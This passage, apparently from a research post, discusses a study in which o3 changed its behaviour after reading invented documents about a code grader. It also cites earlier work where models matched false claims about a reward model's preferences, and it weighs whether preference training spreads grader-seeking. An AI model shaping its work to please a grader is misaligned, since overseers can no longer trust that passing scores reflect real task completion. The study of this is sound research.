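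This result doesn't establish that training on preference labels makes a model more likely to seek a grader's approval. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, and o3 went through extensive reinforcement learning on tasks where a grader scored its work. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested. They also cite earlier work in which models learned false claims about a reward model's preferences and changed their behaviour to match. That work is closer to preference training, but it doesn't establish that preference labels have this effect either.

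The risk is probably greater in online training than in DPO on stored pairs. But a model can learn about graders in one stage of training and use that knowledge in another, so even a policy trained with ordinary DPO may already tend to follow graders.
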